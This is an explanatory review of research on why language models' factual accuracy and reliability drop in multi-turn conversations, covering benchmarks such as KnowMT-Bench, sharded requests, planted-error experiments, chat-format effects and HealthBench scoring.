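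When the question ended a conversation, Gemini-3.1-Pro lost two points of recall, while Gemini-2.5-Pro lost five. Gemini-3.1-Pro's contradiction score stayed at 2.4%, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's rose from 3.0% to 4.3%. This suggests that newer models may lose less accuracy in conversation, but the comparison covers only two models from one company.

Most of the other models date from 2024 and 2025. As of December 2026, KnowMT-Bench has no published results for any model newer than Gemini-3.1-Pro. It is therefore unknown whether the drop in F1 persists in current models, and other tests provide only indirect evidence.

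TurnWise has the most similar design, as it also compares each model's replies with and without a conversation. A score of 50% would mean the conversation made no difference. Graf and colleagues report 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 47.6% for GPT-5.2. Nine of the ten models scored below 50%, and the other, Qwen 3 8B, scored 53.2%.

These are judgements of overall quality, not factual accuracy. The earlier replies also came from an older version of GPT-4, and a newer model might have written better ones. In a separate comparison that adjusts for length, Graf and colleagues measured how often each model's replies beat the older model's reply to the request alone. GPT-5.2 won 83.5% of the time without a conversation and 82.1% with one, while GPT-5 Chat fell from 88.5% to 83.5%.

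Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions whose answers are names, dates or short phrases. Without retrieved documents, the average score fell from 0.230 to 0.190 when a simulated user revealed the question piece by piece. They scored only the text that a model marked as its answer, so a long explanation around it couldn't lower the score. This 17% drop is larger than the average in KnowMT-Bench, but it could come from having to put the question together, because the simulated user never asks the complete question in one message.

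In *KnowMT-Bench*, by contrast, the complete question is always present, and the earlier turns are extra. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) has a condition closer to this, though its tasks are coding, databases, actions and maths. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, on tasks that the user had spread over several turns. Further discussion that added no new requirement lowered their accuracy by another 4.4 percentage points. The size of the effect varied, and in coding, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn condition.

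Two health-related tests report similar or larger gaps, but they compare scores on different questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's dropped from 58.2 to 50.2. The follow-up questions may be harder, and the test has no scores for the same follow-ups asked alone.

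*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, has the same limitation. Models averaged 0.742 on its single-turn tasks and 0.685 on its multi-turn tasks, where only the last reply is scored. The researchers explicitly decline to attribute the lower score to the conversation, because the multi-turn tasks may be harder and their scoring criteria may be stricter.

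## Length, noise and errors in the history as causes

When the last question is self-contained, the model doesn't need the earlier turns, but they still change its input. They make it longer with text that is often irrelevant to the question and may be false. They also give it the format of a conversation, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and this format could affect how the model writes, regardless of what the messages say.

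In an ordinary conversation, all four change together. Chen and colleagues tried to separate them in smaller experiments. They conclude that length makes answers wordier, and that factual accuracy falls mainly because of noise in the model's own earlier replies, particularly false statements on the same subject. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second.

### Longer histories

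One experiment compared conversations with different numbers of turns. Each question has only one conversation, so the two-turn and five-turn groups contain different questions. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues measured how far each score $m$ moved from its value for the same questions asked alone:

$$\Delta m = \frac{m_{\text{conversation}} - m_{\text{alone}}}{m_{\text{alone}}}$$

Tokens per correct fact rose steadily with the number of turns. F1 was lower than for single questions at every conversation length, but neither F1 nor the contradiction score had a clear trend from two turns to five. Much of the drop in F1 seems to occur with just one earlier turn. However, the five-turn group has only 81 conversations, so a modest trend could be hard to detect.

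Another experiment kept the questions the same and cut Qwen-2.5-7B's history to different numbers of tokens. With more history, the model's answers became wordier and F1 fell slightly, while contradictions again showed no clear trend. This is a fairer comparison, but a longer history also contains more statements, both true and false, so something other than length may have caused the slight fall in F1.

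Other researchers have tried to isolate the effect of length by adding filler. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) masked the filler so that the model could not read it, and it only added distance between the relevant text and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, the performance of Llama-3 and Mistral still dropped by at least 7.9%. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that this method measures the effect of length. In its retrieval test with 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 96% to 99% when the model could read the neutral filler, but 48% to 54% when the same filler was masked. Masking may lower accuracy because it creates long gaps that models never encounter in training.

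Histories in KnowMT-Bench are much shorter. The cap on reply length limits even four earlier replies to 4,096 tokens, and most questions come after only one or two. At 4,096 tokens, readable neutral filler lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, from 59.1% to 57.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Blank space of the same length lowered it to 36.0%, though it had no such effect at 2,048 tokens. Earlier replies are ordinary sentences and probably resemble the filler more than the blank space, so length alone is unlikely to explain much of the drop in F1.

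*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini in conversations of 100 turns. The model's accuracy averaged 0.61 over the first five turns and 0.09 after turn 20. When a verified summary replaced the history, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.65. The summary was both shorter than the history and free of its errors, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of errors.

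### Accurate replies in place of the model's own

For 100 finance questions, Chen and colleagues replaced Qwen-2.5-7B's earlier replies with replies backed by evidence. The model's last answers then scored better than its answers to the same questions asked without a conversation. So a history does not always harm the answer to a self-contained question, and can improve it.

The new replies may have differed from the originals in ways other than accuracy, so the improvement doesn't establish that errors in the original replies caused the harm. The new replies could contain part of the gold answer. In the vehicle-tax conversation, the government page that covers current policies also lists the documents for Northern Ireland, so a reply based on it might name them before the user asks. The new replies may also have been shorter or closer in style to the gold answers. A model that imitates a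 concise history would make fewer unsupported statements, and its F1 would rise even if its answer covered the same facts. Swapping in GPT-4o's replies also improved the weaker models' answers, but those replies may have differed in the same ways.

A more precise test would correct only the false statements in the model's own replies. It would also need to control for length, as *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* does in its experiments with neutralized replies.

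### Planted errors

The noise experiment instead made the history worse. Chen and colleagues selected 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well when asked each one alone, with an F1 of at least 60% and no contradictions. They kept the last question and changed only the content of the turn before it, in three ways. Before the question about Northern Ireland, for example, an unrelated true reply might describe how plants make sugar, an unrelated false reply might describe this incorrectly, and a related false reply might be that UK drivers no longer need insurance.

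| Preceding turn | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the last question | least harm | more harm |
| Related to the last question | not tested | most harm |

F1 fell and contradictions rose with each step from unrelated true text to related false text. With related errors, GPT-4o also used many more tokens per correct fact. This order makes sense because a false statement about insurance, unlike one about plants, can directly affect an answer about insurance documents.

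The way the questions were selected exaggerates the drop from the single-question scores. GPT-4o's average F1 is 29%, and these 85 answers had scored more than twice that, some probably by luck. The judge gets about one verdict in six wrong, and a differently worded answer of the same quality would tend to score lower. The contradiction score started at zero for every question, so it could only rise. Comparisons among the three altered histories avoid this problem because they all use the same 85 questions.

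The untested combination matters most for ordinary conversations, which consist largely of related statements that are probably true. Such statements may do some harm. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, neutral clarification made all eight models less accurate, though on other kinds of task. But the evidence-backed replies in the finance experiment, which were also related and true, helped.

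Planted errors may also be worse than natural ones. On single questions, few of GPT-4o's statements contradicted the gold answers. Some of its other statements may have been false too, but its replies were probably seldom wrong about the central point. In the main experiment, where GPT-4o wrote its own history, its F1 did not fall significantly. The planted errors misled GPT-4o, but the errors in its own conversations seem too few or too mild to affect its score much.

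### Errors that the model makes by itself

To see whether natural errors matter, Chen and colleagues correlated the quality of a model's unaltered earlier replies with the quality of its last answer. The correlation was 0.36 for F1 and 0.25 for contradictions. Squaring these figures shows that about 13% of the variation in the last answer for F1, and 6% for contradictions, goes along with variation in the earlier replies. Chen and colleagues don't state the sample size, but the p-values imply about 100 conversations, which would give 95% confidence intervals of about 0.18 to 0.52 for the F1 correlation and 0.06 to 0.43 for the contradiction correlation.

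Difficulty could produce the same correlation without any influence from the earlier replies. A model that knows a lot about UK vehicle tax will tend to do well on all three questions in that conversation, and a model that knows little will tend to do badly on all three. The single-question score offers a way to check this. Write $E$ for the quality of the earlier replies, $L$ for the F1 of the last answer and $S$ for the F1 of the answer to the same question asked alone. The correlation between $E$ and $L$ after adjusting for $S$ is

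$$r_{EL \cdot S} = \frac{r_{EL} - r_{ES}\,r_{LS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ES}^2)(1-r_{LS}^2)}}$$

If $E$ and $L$ each correlated at 0.6 with $S$, the numerator would be $0.36 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0$, and difficulty would account for the whole relationship. If $r_{ES}$ were only 0.3, the adjusted correlation would be about 0.24, and the earlier replies could still plausibly have some influence. KnowMT-Bench already includes the single-question scores, so this check would need no new answers from the models.

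Chen and colleagues also examined the inside of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. When a model writes a token $t$, it gives each earlier token $j$ an attention weight $A_{tj}$, which is roughly how much it draws on that token. The researchers added up these weights over the correct parts of the last answer. They counted a weight as positive if increasing it would have made the last answer more likely and as negative if it would have made the answer less likely:

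$$I_j = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t} A_{tj}\,\text{sign}(G_{tj})$$

Here $G_{tj}$ is the gradient, which gives the direction of that effect, and $Z$ is a constant for averaging. The full version also sums over the model's layers and attention heads. Tokens in the history averaged −0.0025 in Qwen2.5-7B and −0.0029 in Llama-3.1-8B, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the history acts like noise.

This is weak evidence about accuracy, because the gradient concerns the probability of the answer the model gave, whether or not it was right. Llama-3.1-8B has the more negative value of the two, yet its F1 rose slightly after a conversation.

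### How one mistake leads to another

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how models build on their own errors. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions to which the models often gave a wrong answer followed by a false explanation. When asked about the false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as incorrect and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models had therefore made many claims that they could identify as false in another context, apparently to justify an answer they had already given. Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing.

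Newer models still build on their own errors. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) asked three models 200 short factual questions each, and 128 of the 600 responses contained a wrong fact followed by at least one claim that built on it. After responses in which the model hedged or refused were excluded, ALLaM-2-7B accounted for 72 of the remaining cases and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, for 18.

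A run of false claims does not by itself prove that one causes the next, because a model may simply know little about the subject. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the chance of a false claim after another false claim with the chance after a true one:

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{P(\text{next claim false} \mid \text{this claim false})}{P(\text{next claim false} \mid \text{this claim true})}$$

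For Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this ratio rose with size from 1.08 to 1.71. It stayed above 1 when the analysis included only answers with both true and false claims. This restriction excludes answers on subjects where the model got everything wrong. The control is incomplete because two neighbouring claims may still concern the same difficult detail.

Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball faster in larger models, and a first mistake does raise a larger model's risk of a second by a larger factor. But the larger model is still less likely to make that second mistake. As model size increased, the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying these figures by the ratios shows that the chance of a false claim after a false one also fell, from about 80% to about 50%.

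These three studies look at errors within one answer. In a conversation, the first mistake may be several messages back, and the next question may be about something else. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect across turns with a simple task. The model receives a dictionary $D$ that assigns a number to each of a set of words. In turn $t$, the user gives a word $k_t$, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total:

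$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t]$$

Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with prepared ones and varied the share that contained wrong totals. If the history is entirely correct, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 must come from something other than past mistakes, such as length. If accuracy at the same turn falls further as the share of errors rises, the errors are responsible. The researchers found both effects. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also became less accurate as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a series of mistakes with more mistakes.

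This is the clearest separation of length from errors, but adding numbers is very different from recalling facts about medicine or tax, and one result doesn't fully carry over to KnowMT-Bench. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected even when every earlier total was wrong. In KnowMT-Bench, three of the four models that reason before answering had a significantly lower F1 after a conversation, and two of these, Gemini-2.5-Pro and QwQ-32B, also contradicted the gold answers significantly more. The fourth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, had no significant drop in F1 and no rise in its contradiction score. The dictionary may explain the difference, because it lets a model look up the number again, while a model that recalls a fact from memory has nothing to check it against. Chen and colleagues also limited the Gemini models to 256 tokens of reasoning, which may have been too few for Gemini-2.5-Pro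 to reconsider an earlier claim.

Accuracy falls more when the history contains a wrong answer to the same question. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 problems about shapes. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the history presented an incorrect answer as the model's own earlier reply, and by 39% when the user suggested it. In tests of three small open models on six sets of questions, accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one planted mistake and by 24% to 62% after the same mistake appeared five times.

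The models often repeated the planted answer. On difficult science questions with four options, seven open models gave the planted answer in 65% to 94% of their wrong responses after five repetitions, compared with the third expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. Nam and colleagues had chosen the planted option at random, so it was often not a mistake the model would have made by itself. Accuracy before the planted mistakes correlated only weakly with accuracy after them, so being able to solve a problem gave little protection.

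That last result shows that an error in the history can make a model answer a question wrongly when it could otherwise answer correctly. The concern about difficulty in KnowMT-Bench remains, though, because the errors there were the model's own rather than planted, and a model makes more errors on subjects that are harder for it.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found a less direct form of copying in 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Failed attempts in the input lowered performance by 10% to 20%, and the models' new attempts tended to contain structurally similar errors. The effect persisted even when a model had successfully checked the earlier attempt.

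In KnowMT-Bench, each question in a conversation asks for different information, so a model can't copy a wrong answer in this way. It can only carry over a false premise or detail. Fan and colleagues count a similar error in HalluHard, where models repeat incorrect references from their first reply. The effect should therefore be smaller than in the experiments where models could copy a wrong answer, and appear mainly as contradictions. That fits the small increase in contradicted must-have facts, but it doesn't explain the additional neutral statements, which caused most of the drop in F1.

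### The chat format

The chat format may better explain the fall in F1. Chen and colleagues pasted the whole conversation and the last question into one long message, then asked the model to write the last answer again. F1 rose above its level for single questions, and the answers used fewer tokens per correct fact, but contradictions also increased. The researchers suggest that the chat format makes a model cautious and wordy, and that without it the model gives more facts and takes more risks.

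This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that noise in the history is the main cause of the drop in F1. The pasted message is about as long as the original conversation and contains the same earlier replies, with the same errors and irrelevant details. If these lowered F1, they should have lowered it here too. Planted errors did cause harm in both formats, but the ordinary errors in a model's own replies were evidently not enough to keep F1 down once the format changed.

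One possible reason is that a model in a chat tends to continue in the style of its previous replies. The opening question about the history of UK vehicle taxation calls for a long overview, and the model may write another overview when the user only wants to know about two documents. In a pasted history, the earlier replies are part of the user's message, so the model would be less likely to continue their style. But the request to write the answer again, which the normal chat didn't include, may also have had an effect.

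Pasting the history into a single user message doesn't help in every task. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) made a similar comparison for tasks in which a model operates software tools over several turns. Three Qwen models did about 6% to 8% better with the normal chat format than with the pasted history. Keeping track of which actions the model has already taken may matter more in such tasks. The format clearly affects the results, but which format works better depends on the task and the measure.

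Another experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B raises doubts about noise as the main cause. Chen and colleagues started each conversation with an unrelated question from another field, expecting it to act as noise.

| Condition | Factual F1 | Contradiction score | Tokens per correct fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question by itself | 19.9 | 3.5 | 367 |
| Normal conversation | 17.7 | 3.8 | 544 |
| Conversation with an unrelated opening question | 20.5 | 4.8 | 536 |

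The conversation became longer and noisier, but F1 rose by 2.8 points, more than making up for the original drop. Contradictions also rose, as they did with the pasted history. Tokens per correct fact hardly changed, so the model hadn't returned to the concise style it used for single questions.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the change of subject disrupts the cautious style of a normal conversation. The experiment planted no misinformation, so the result can't confirm that relevant misinformation does more harm than irrelevant noise, although they say it does. The experiment was also a single run with one small model, and they report no significance test for the result.

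An experiment could use the same questions and independently vary the format of the history and the content of the earlier replies. Each model would answer both in the normal chat format and with a pasted history. In each format, the earlier replies would be the model's own, its own with the false statements corrected, or a short placeholder like the one Huang and colleagues used. If F1 fell in the chat format even with placeholders, the content of the earlier replies could not be the cause. If correcting the false statements reduced contradictions in both formats, that would be direct evidence that a model's ordinary mistakes carry over into its last answer.

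## When the last question depends on the earlier turns

The last questions in KnowMT-Bench are self-contained, unlike most messages in real conversations. When a user has spread a request over several turns, the model has to combine the pieces and revise any answer it gave before it had them all. Performance drops much more in tests of such conversations than in KnowMT-Bench.

### One request in several pieces

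Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, turned existing single-turn tests into such conversations by sharding each request, so that the user reveals it piece by piece. In one of the maths problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long Jay will take to be ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

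A language model split the requests into pieces and reworded them. The first piece always stated the goal, and the others had to make sense in any order. To check that no information had been lost, Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times in its original form and ten times as a list of pieces. They dropped requests whose list version scored below 80% of the original, and reviewed the rest by hand. During the conversations, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

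This design provides a baseline for context-dependent questions. Asking a model only the last message, that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, would be pointless, so the comparison is with the complete request $Q$. With $p_1, \ldots, p_k$ for the pieces and $a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1}$ for the model's earlier replies, the three main conditions are

$$M(Q), \qquad M(p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_k), \qquad M(p_1, a_1, p_2, a_2, \ldots, p_k)$$

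In the second condition, the user sends all the pieces as a list in one message. In the third, the user sends one piece per turn. The user provides the same information each time.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 requests, with ten runs per condition. Scores were on average 39% lower when the pieces of a request came one per turn, but only about 5% lower when they came as a list, so the rewording explains little of the drop. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they also had the user repeat the pieces. The table gives average scores on four of the six tasks.

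| How the user gives the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| As a list of pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then a last message with all of them | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The fourth row is the closest to KnowMT-Bench, because the last message is complete and the model could ignore everything before it. For GPT-4o, the whole drop can be divided as follows:

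$$\underbrace{93.0 - 90.9}_{\text{rewording: } 2.1} + \underbrace{90.9 - 76.6}_{\text{history before a complete request: } 14.3} + \underbrace{76.6 - 59.1}_{\text{no complete request: } 17.5} = 33.9$$

About half of GPT-4o's drop therefore disappears when the user states the full request at the end. Another 14.3 points seem to come from interference by the earlier turns. This figure may understate the interference, because a conversation continues until the model answers correctly, which can give it several attempts, while a single message gives it only one.

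In KnowMT-Bench, GPT-4o's F1 fell by only 0.9 points. The two scores measure different things, but the conversation histories also differ. A sharded conversation contains many failed attempts at the problem the model has to solve, while the lead-in questions in KnowMT-Bench cover other information.

### What goes wrong

The best runs got only a little worse, while the results became much less predictable. For each request, Laban and colleagues took the scores from ten runs and calculated

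$$A = P_{90}, \qquad U = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. $A$, which they call aptitude, is roughly how well the model does when things go well, and $U$, unreliability, is the distance between good and bad runs. When the pieces came one per turn, $A$ fell by 16% on average and $U$ more than doubled. The same model with the same request often succeeded in one conversation and failed in the next.

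With a single message, turning off random word choice cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In sharded conversations, about 30 points remained even when random word choice was off for both the model and the simulated user, because hosted models still vary slightly and one different word early on can change everything after it. KnowMT-Bench's scripted questions remove one source of variation, but it runs each conversation only once, so its result may still be a poor guide to how a model does on a given question.

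One common failure is answering too early. In the code and maths tasks, conversations had an average score of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first attempted one in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that a model that answers early fills gaps with assumptions, then fails to drop them when the user supplies the real details. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the model may answer early more often on harder requests.

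By the end of a sharded conversation, answers were also 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message, and even fully correct programs were 27% longer. Answers in KnowMT-Bench also became wordier, and much of the fall in F1 there comes from a penalty for extra material. The lower scores for code can't come from such a penalty, because a program gets full marks if it passes its tests, however long it is.

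Splitting a task over several turns doesn't always make a model perform worse. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini got no worse at a translation task in which each message added two sentences of a German document and asked for an English version of everything so far. The model could translate the new sentences and leave its earlier translation unchanged, whereas a new condition in a maths problem can change the whole answer. KnowMT-Bench's questions are more like the translation task, because the model can answer each one without revising its previous answer.

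None of the six tasks tests whether a model can recall facts. They are writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising supplied documents. The summaries come closest to long-form question answering. After eight turns, 20% of their citations were to documents from the last turn and only 8% to documents from the second or third. A model that makes less use of the middle of a conversation could also miss a medical detail the user mentioned there, but the experiment didn't test that. For short factual answers, the drop that Handa and Azad measured on sharded questions also appeared with retrieval.

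Later experiments still show the drop. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), untrained baseline models lost at least 31% on sharded maths problems. Training a model to match its own single-turn performance closed 75% to 100% of the gap. So these models could solve the problems but had trouble using information that arrived in pieces.

### Spreading, clarifying and changing

Sharding both splits up the request and makes the conversation longer. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* partly separates these two changes. It uses 414 of the requests from Laban and colleagues and scores only the last answer. In one version, the user only reveals the pieces of the request. In another, the user also asks two neutral questions about one requirement, without changing the task or its correct answer.

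Accuracy averaged 91.7% across eight models when the request came in one message. It fell to 55.4% when the request was spread over several turns, and to 51.0% when the neutral questions were added. The size of these changes varied by task.

| Task | One message | Spread over turns | With neutral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 93.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| Code | 86.9 | 74.8 | 62.8 |
| Database queries | 91.5 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
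| Tool calls | 94.8 | 45.6 | 41.5 |

The neutral questions made no difference to database queries, and about two thirds of their overall effect came from code. Three of the eight models account for most of the effect in code. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, fell from 88% to 58%. The questions in the coding tasks are about the function's name, and a program that uses the wrong name is marked as failing even if it otherwise works, so part of this drop may come from naming errors. It would be risky to apply the 4.4 points to factual questions.

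The 36.3 points also include any harm done by the model's own earlier replies, which are in the history too, so they don't measure only the difficulty of combining the pieces. A version with a complete request at the end, like the one Laban and colleagues tried, would have helped to separate the two effects.

In two further versions, the user proposes a change and then either accepts or rejects it. For instance, four bags cost $300, and the user considers buying only two. If the user rejects the change, the right answer is still $300. Rejected changes lowered accuracy by 8.1 points compared with the plain sharded version, and accepted changes lowered it by 5.6. In absolute terms, the drops were about the same when the proposals and decisions were part of a single message, at 7.5 and 5.7 points. Text about a requirement that no longer applies seems to mislead models whether it appears in a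 conversation or a single message.

The errors fit this explanation. The rejected proposal appeared in 60% of the answers that became wrong after a rejection, and the old requirement appeared in 31% of the answers that became wrong after an accepted change. Repetition lowered accuracy further. In a test of four models, accuracy fell by 8.1 points after four rounds of neutral questions and by 20.8 points after four rejected proposals, with the largest loss in the first round.

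A user asking about vehicle tax might similarly write that they had planned to register the vehicle in England but will now register it in Northern Ireland. A model that keeps using the old plan would leave out the additional documents needed for Northern Ireland. KnowMT-Bench can't detect this mistake because its users never change their minds.

### Replacing the model's replies

Removing the content of the model's earlier replies is another way to measure how much harm they do. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* took finished sharded conversations and replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged." The user's messages stayed the same, so the model still had the whole request when it wrote the last answer again.

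Removing the content of the models' replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, across 2,973 conversations with five models. The 95% confidence interval for this gain of 0.027 is 0.013 to 0.041. Spreading the request over several turns had lowered the models' scores by about 0.19 on average, so the removal recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

That small average hides larger changes in both directions. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the results were:

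| Original result | Conversations | Changed after the edit | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 595 | 303 became successes | 50.9% |
| Succeeded | 1,329 | 195 became failures | 14.7% |

The net gain is 108 successes out of 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points. The average change was a gain of 0.223 for tool calls and a loss of 0.133 for code. A tool call may need only the right values from the user's messages, whereas a model writing a program can build on a draft that already works. Overall, results fell by 0.149 for DeepSeek V3.2 and rose for the other four models.

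Some failures would have become successes if the model had tried again, so the researchers had Qwen3-14B rewrite the last answer in 40 conversations, once with the original history and once with the replacements. The answers written with the edited history scored 0.358 higher, which confirms that the edit had an effect beyond that of a second attempt. The 40 conversations were drawn from those that had gone badly, so the size of the gain doesn't apply to conversations in general.

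Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the history, so the researchers ran a length control on 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged." until it matched the original reply's word count. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word. The content of the replies evidently mattered more than their word count. The control isn't exact, because texts with the same word count can have different token counts, and a page of one repeated word is itself unusual input.

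The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the complete request. After each edit, the model regenerated all the later replies. At least one edit improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations. But each conversation had about six edits, so some would have improved the result by luck. Averaged over conversations, 31.5% of the edits helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% did harm. On a smaller set, there was still a gain of 0.085 compared with unedited reruns.

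The effect of editing a reply had almost no correlation with the reply's distance from the last message, so keeping only the most recent replies would not reliably remove the harmful ones.

The experiment also included newer models than most of those in KnowMT-Bench. When the request was spread over turns, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 0.137 and Grok 4.5's by 0.164, compared with 0.193 to 0.224 for GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Newer models may be less affected, but their losses are still considerable. The size of the loss didn't simply follow ability, since Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete requests but Luna had the smallest loss.

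### How much real follow-up questions need

Sharded requests are an extreme case, since nearly every message adds a condition to the same problem. Messages in real conversations are less closely connected, and Huang and colleagues tested how much of the history models need to answer them. Four models answered users' follow-up messages from logged chats on subjects such as coding, science and business, with the full history and with reduced versions of it. The researchers then used GPT-5 to compare the replies for quality and for staying on topic.

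| What the model receives besides the new message | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | often as good or better |
| Only the previous turn | often about as good |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | somewhat worse |
| Nothing | much worse |

Users do rely on the earlier conversation, as the last row shows, but they seldom need the full wording of the model's replies. Besides the self-contained messages, many referred only to the previous turn or gave enough detail for the model to start again from the user's own messages. When summaries replaced full replies, the median answer was also about 25% shorter. Full replies sometimes led the models to repeat old material, which could explain some of the extra statements in KnowMT-Bench.

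In the main experiment, the history contained the logged replies, which another model had usually written. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, omitting them often did not lower the judge's ratings. But the judge rated general quality, and a reply can read well while leaving out an essential fact. The result suggests that earlier replies are often unnecessary, but a test of factual accuracy would need to confirm this.

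They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies, from 150 conversations, for mistakes caused by earlier replies. It flagged 14.3% of them for carrying over something they shouldn't have. The most common problem, with 39 cases, was following an earlier reply when the user had asked for something different. Another 30 cases involved reused code, and in 27, under 4% of all the replies checked, the model repeated an earlier false fact or treated it as true. That last figure is rough because it comes from a single model judge, but it suggests that repeated factual errors are uncommon in everyday conversations.

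To separate the effects of content and length, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, taken from Wikipedia or from random code. None of the 96 flagged cases in the three main categories remained. This was almost bound to happen, since a model can't repeat a false fact that is no longer in its input. The test shows that length alone didn't produce these errors, but not that length is harmless, because the researchers rechecked only replies they had already flagged. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for its "unrelated garbage text", as if it had written the filler itself.

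### HealthBench and criteria for one conversation

The studies above either score tasks with a single right answer or compare general quality. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores open-ended answers about health at the end of a conversation. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it has 5,000 conversations, and language models wrote most of them from situations that physicians had listed. The rest came from physicians who tried to make models fail and from a set of common health searches. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the scoring criteria.

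The tested model replies to the user's last message, and only that reply counts. As HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes, the criteria are specific to the conversation and cover matters such as which facts the reply should include and whether it avoids technical jargon. There are 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Each is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful, and a grader based on GPT-4.1 decides which ones the reply meets, TechRound reports. The score is the points earned as a share of the maximum, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* explains. With $w_i$ for the points attached to criterion $i$,

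$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\text{met}} w_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Suppose a HealthBench conversation has two good criteria, worth 8 and 5 points, and one bad one worth −7. A reply that meets the first good criterion and the bad one scores $(8 - 7)/13 \approx 0.08$. K-QA would report the same reply as covering half of the essential points and making one error. HealthBench combines coverage and errors in one number, so a low score could mean the reply left out a lot or included something dangerous.

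These criteria differ from must-have facts mainly because the physicians had read the conversation when they wrote the criteria. If the user asking about the antibiotic Macrobid has said he is a 60-year-old man, the physicians can leave the pregnancy warning out of the criteria or deduct points from a reply that includes it. They can also award points to a reply that uses what the user said earlier or asks for information the user hasn't given.

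When the last question depends on the earlier turns, the last message alone is a poor baseline, as it is with TREC's gold answers for particular conversations. OpenAI publishes scores for its recent models as averages over all conversations and doesn't break them down by number of turns.

### Length counts in the other direction

Additional true statements can lower F1 in KnowMT-Bench, but in HealthBench they usually don't lower the score and may meet another criterion. If a conversation makes a model's answers longer, its score could therefore fall on one test and rise on the other without any change in its knowledge.

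OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting the scores to a standard length of 2,000 characters. For HealthBench, with $L$ for the average length of the answers, the formula is

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - 2.99 \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

| Model | Score | Average length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
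| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

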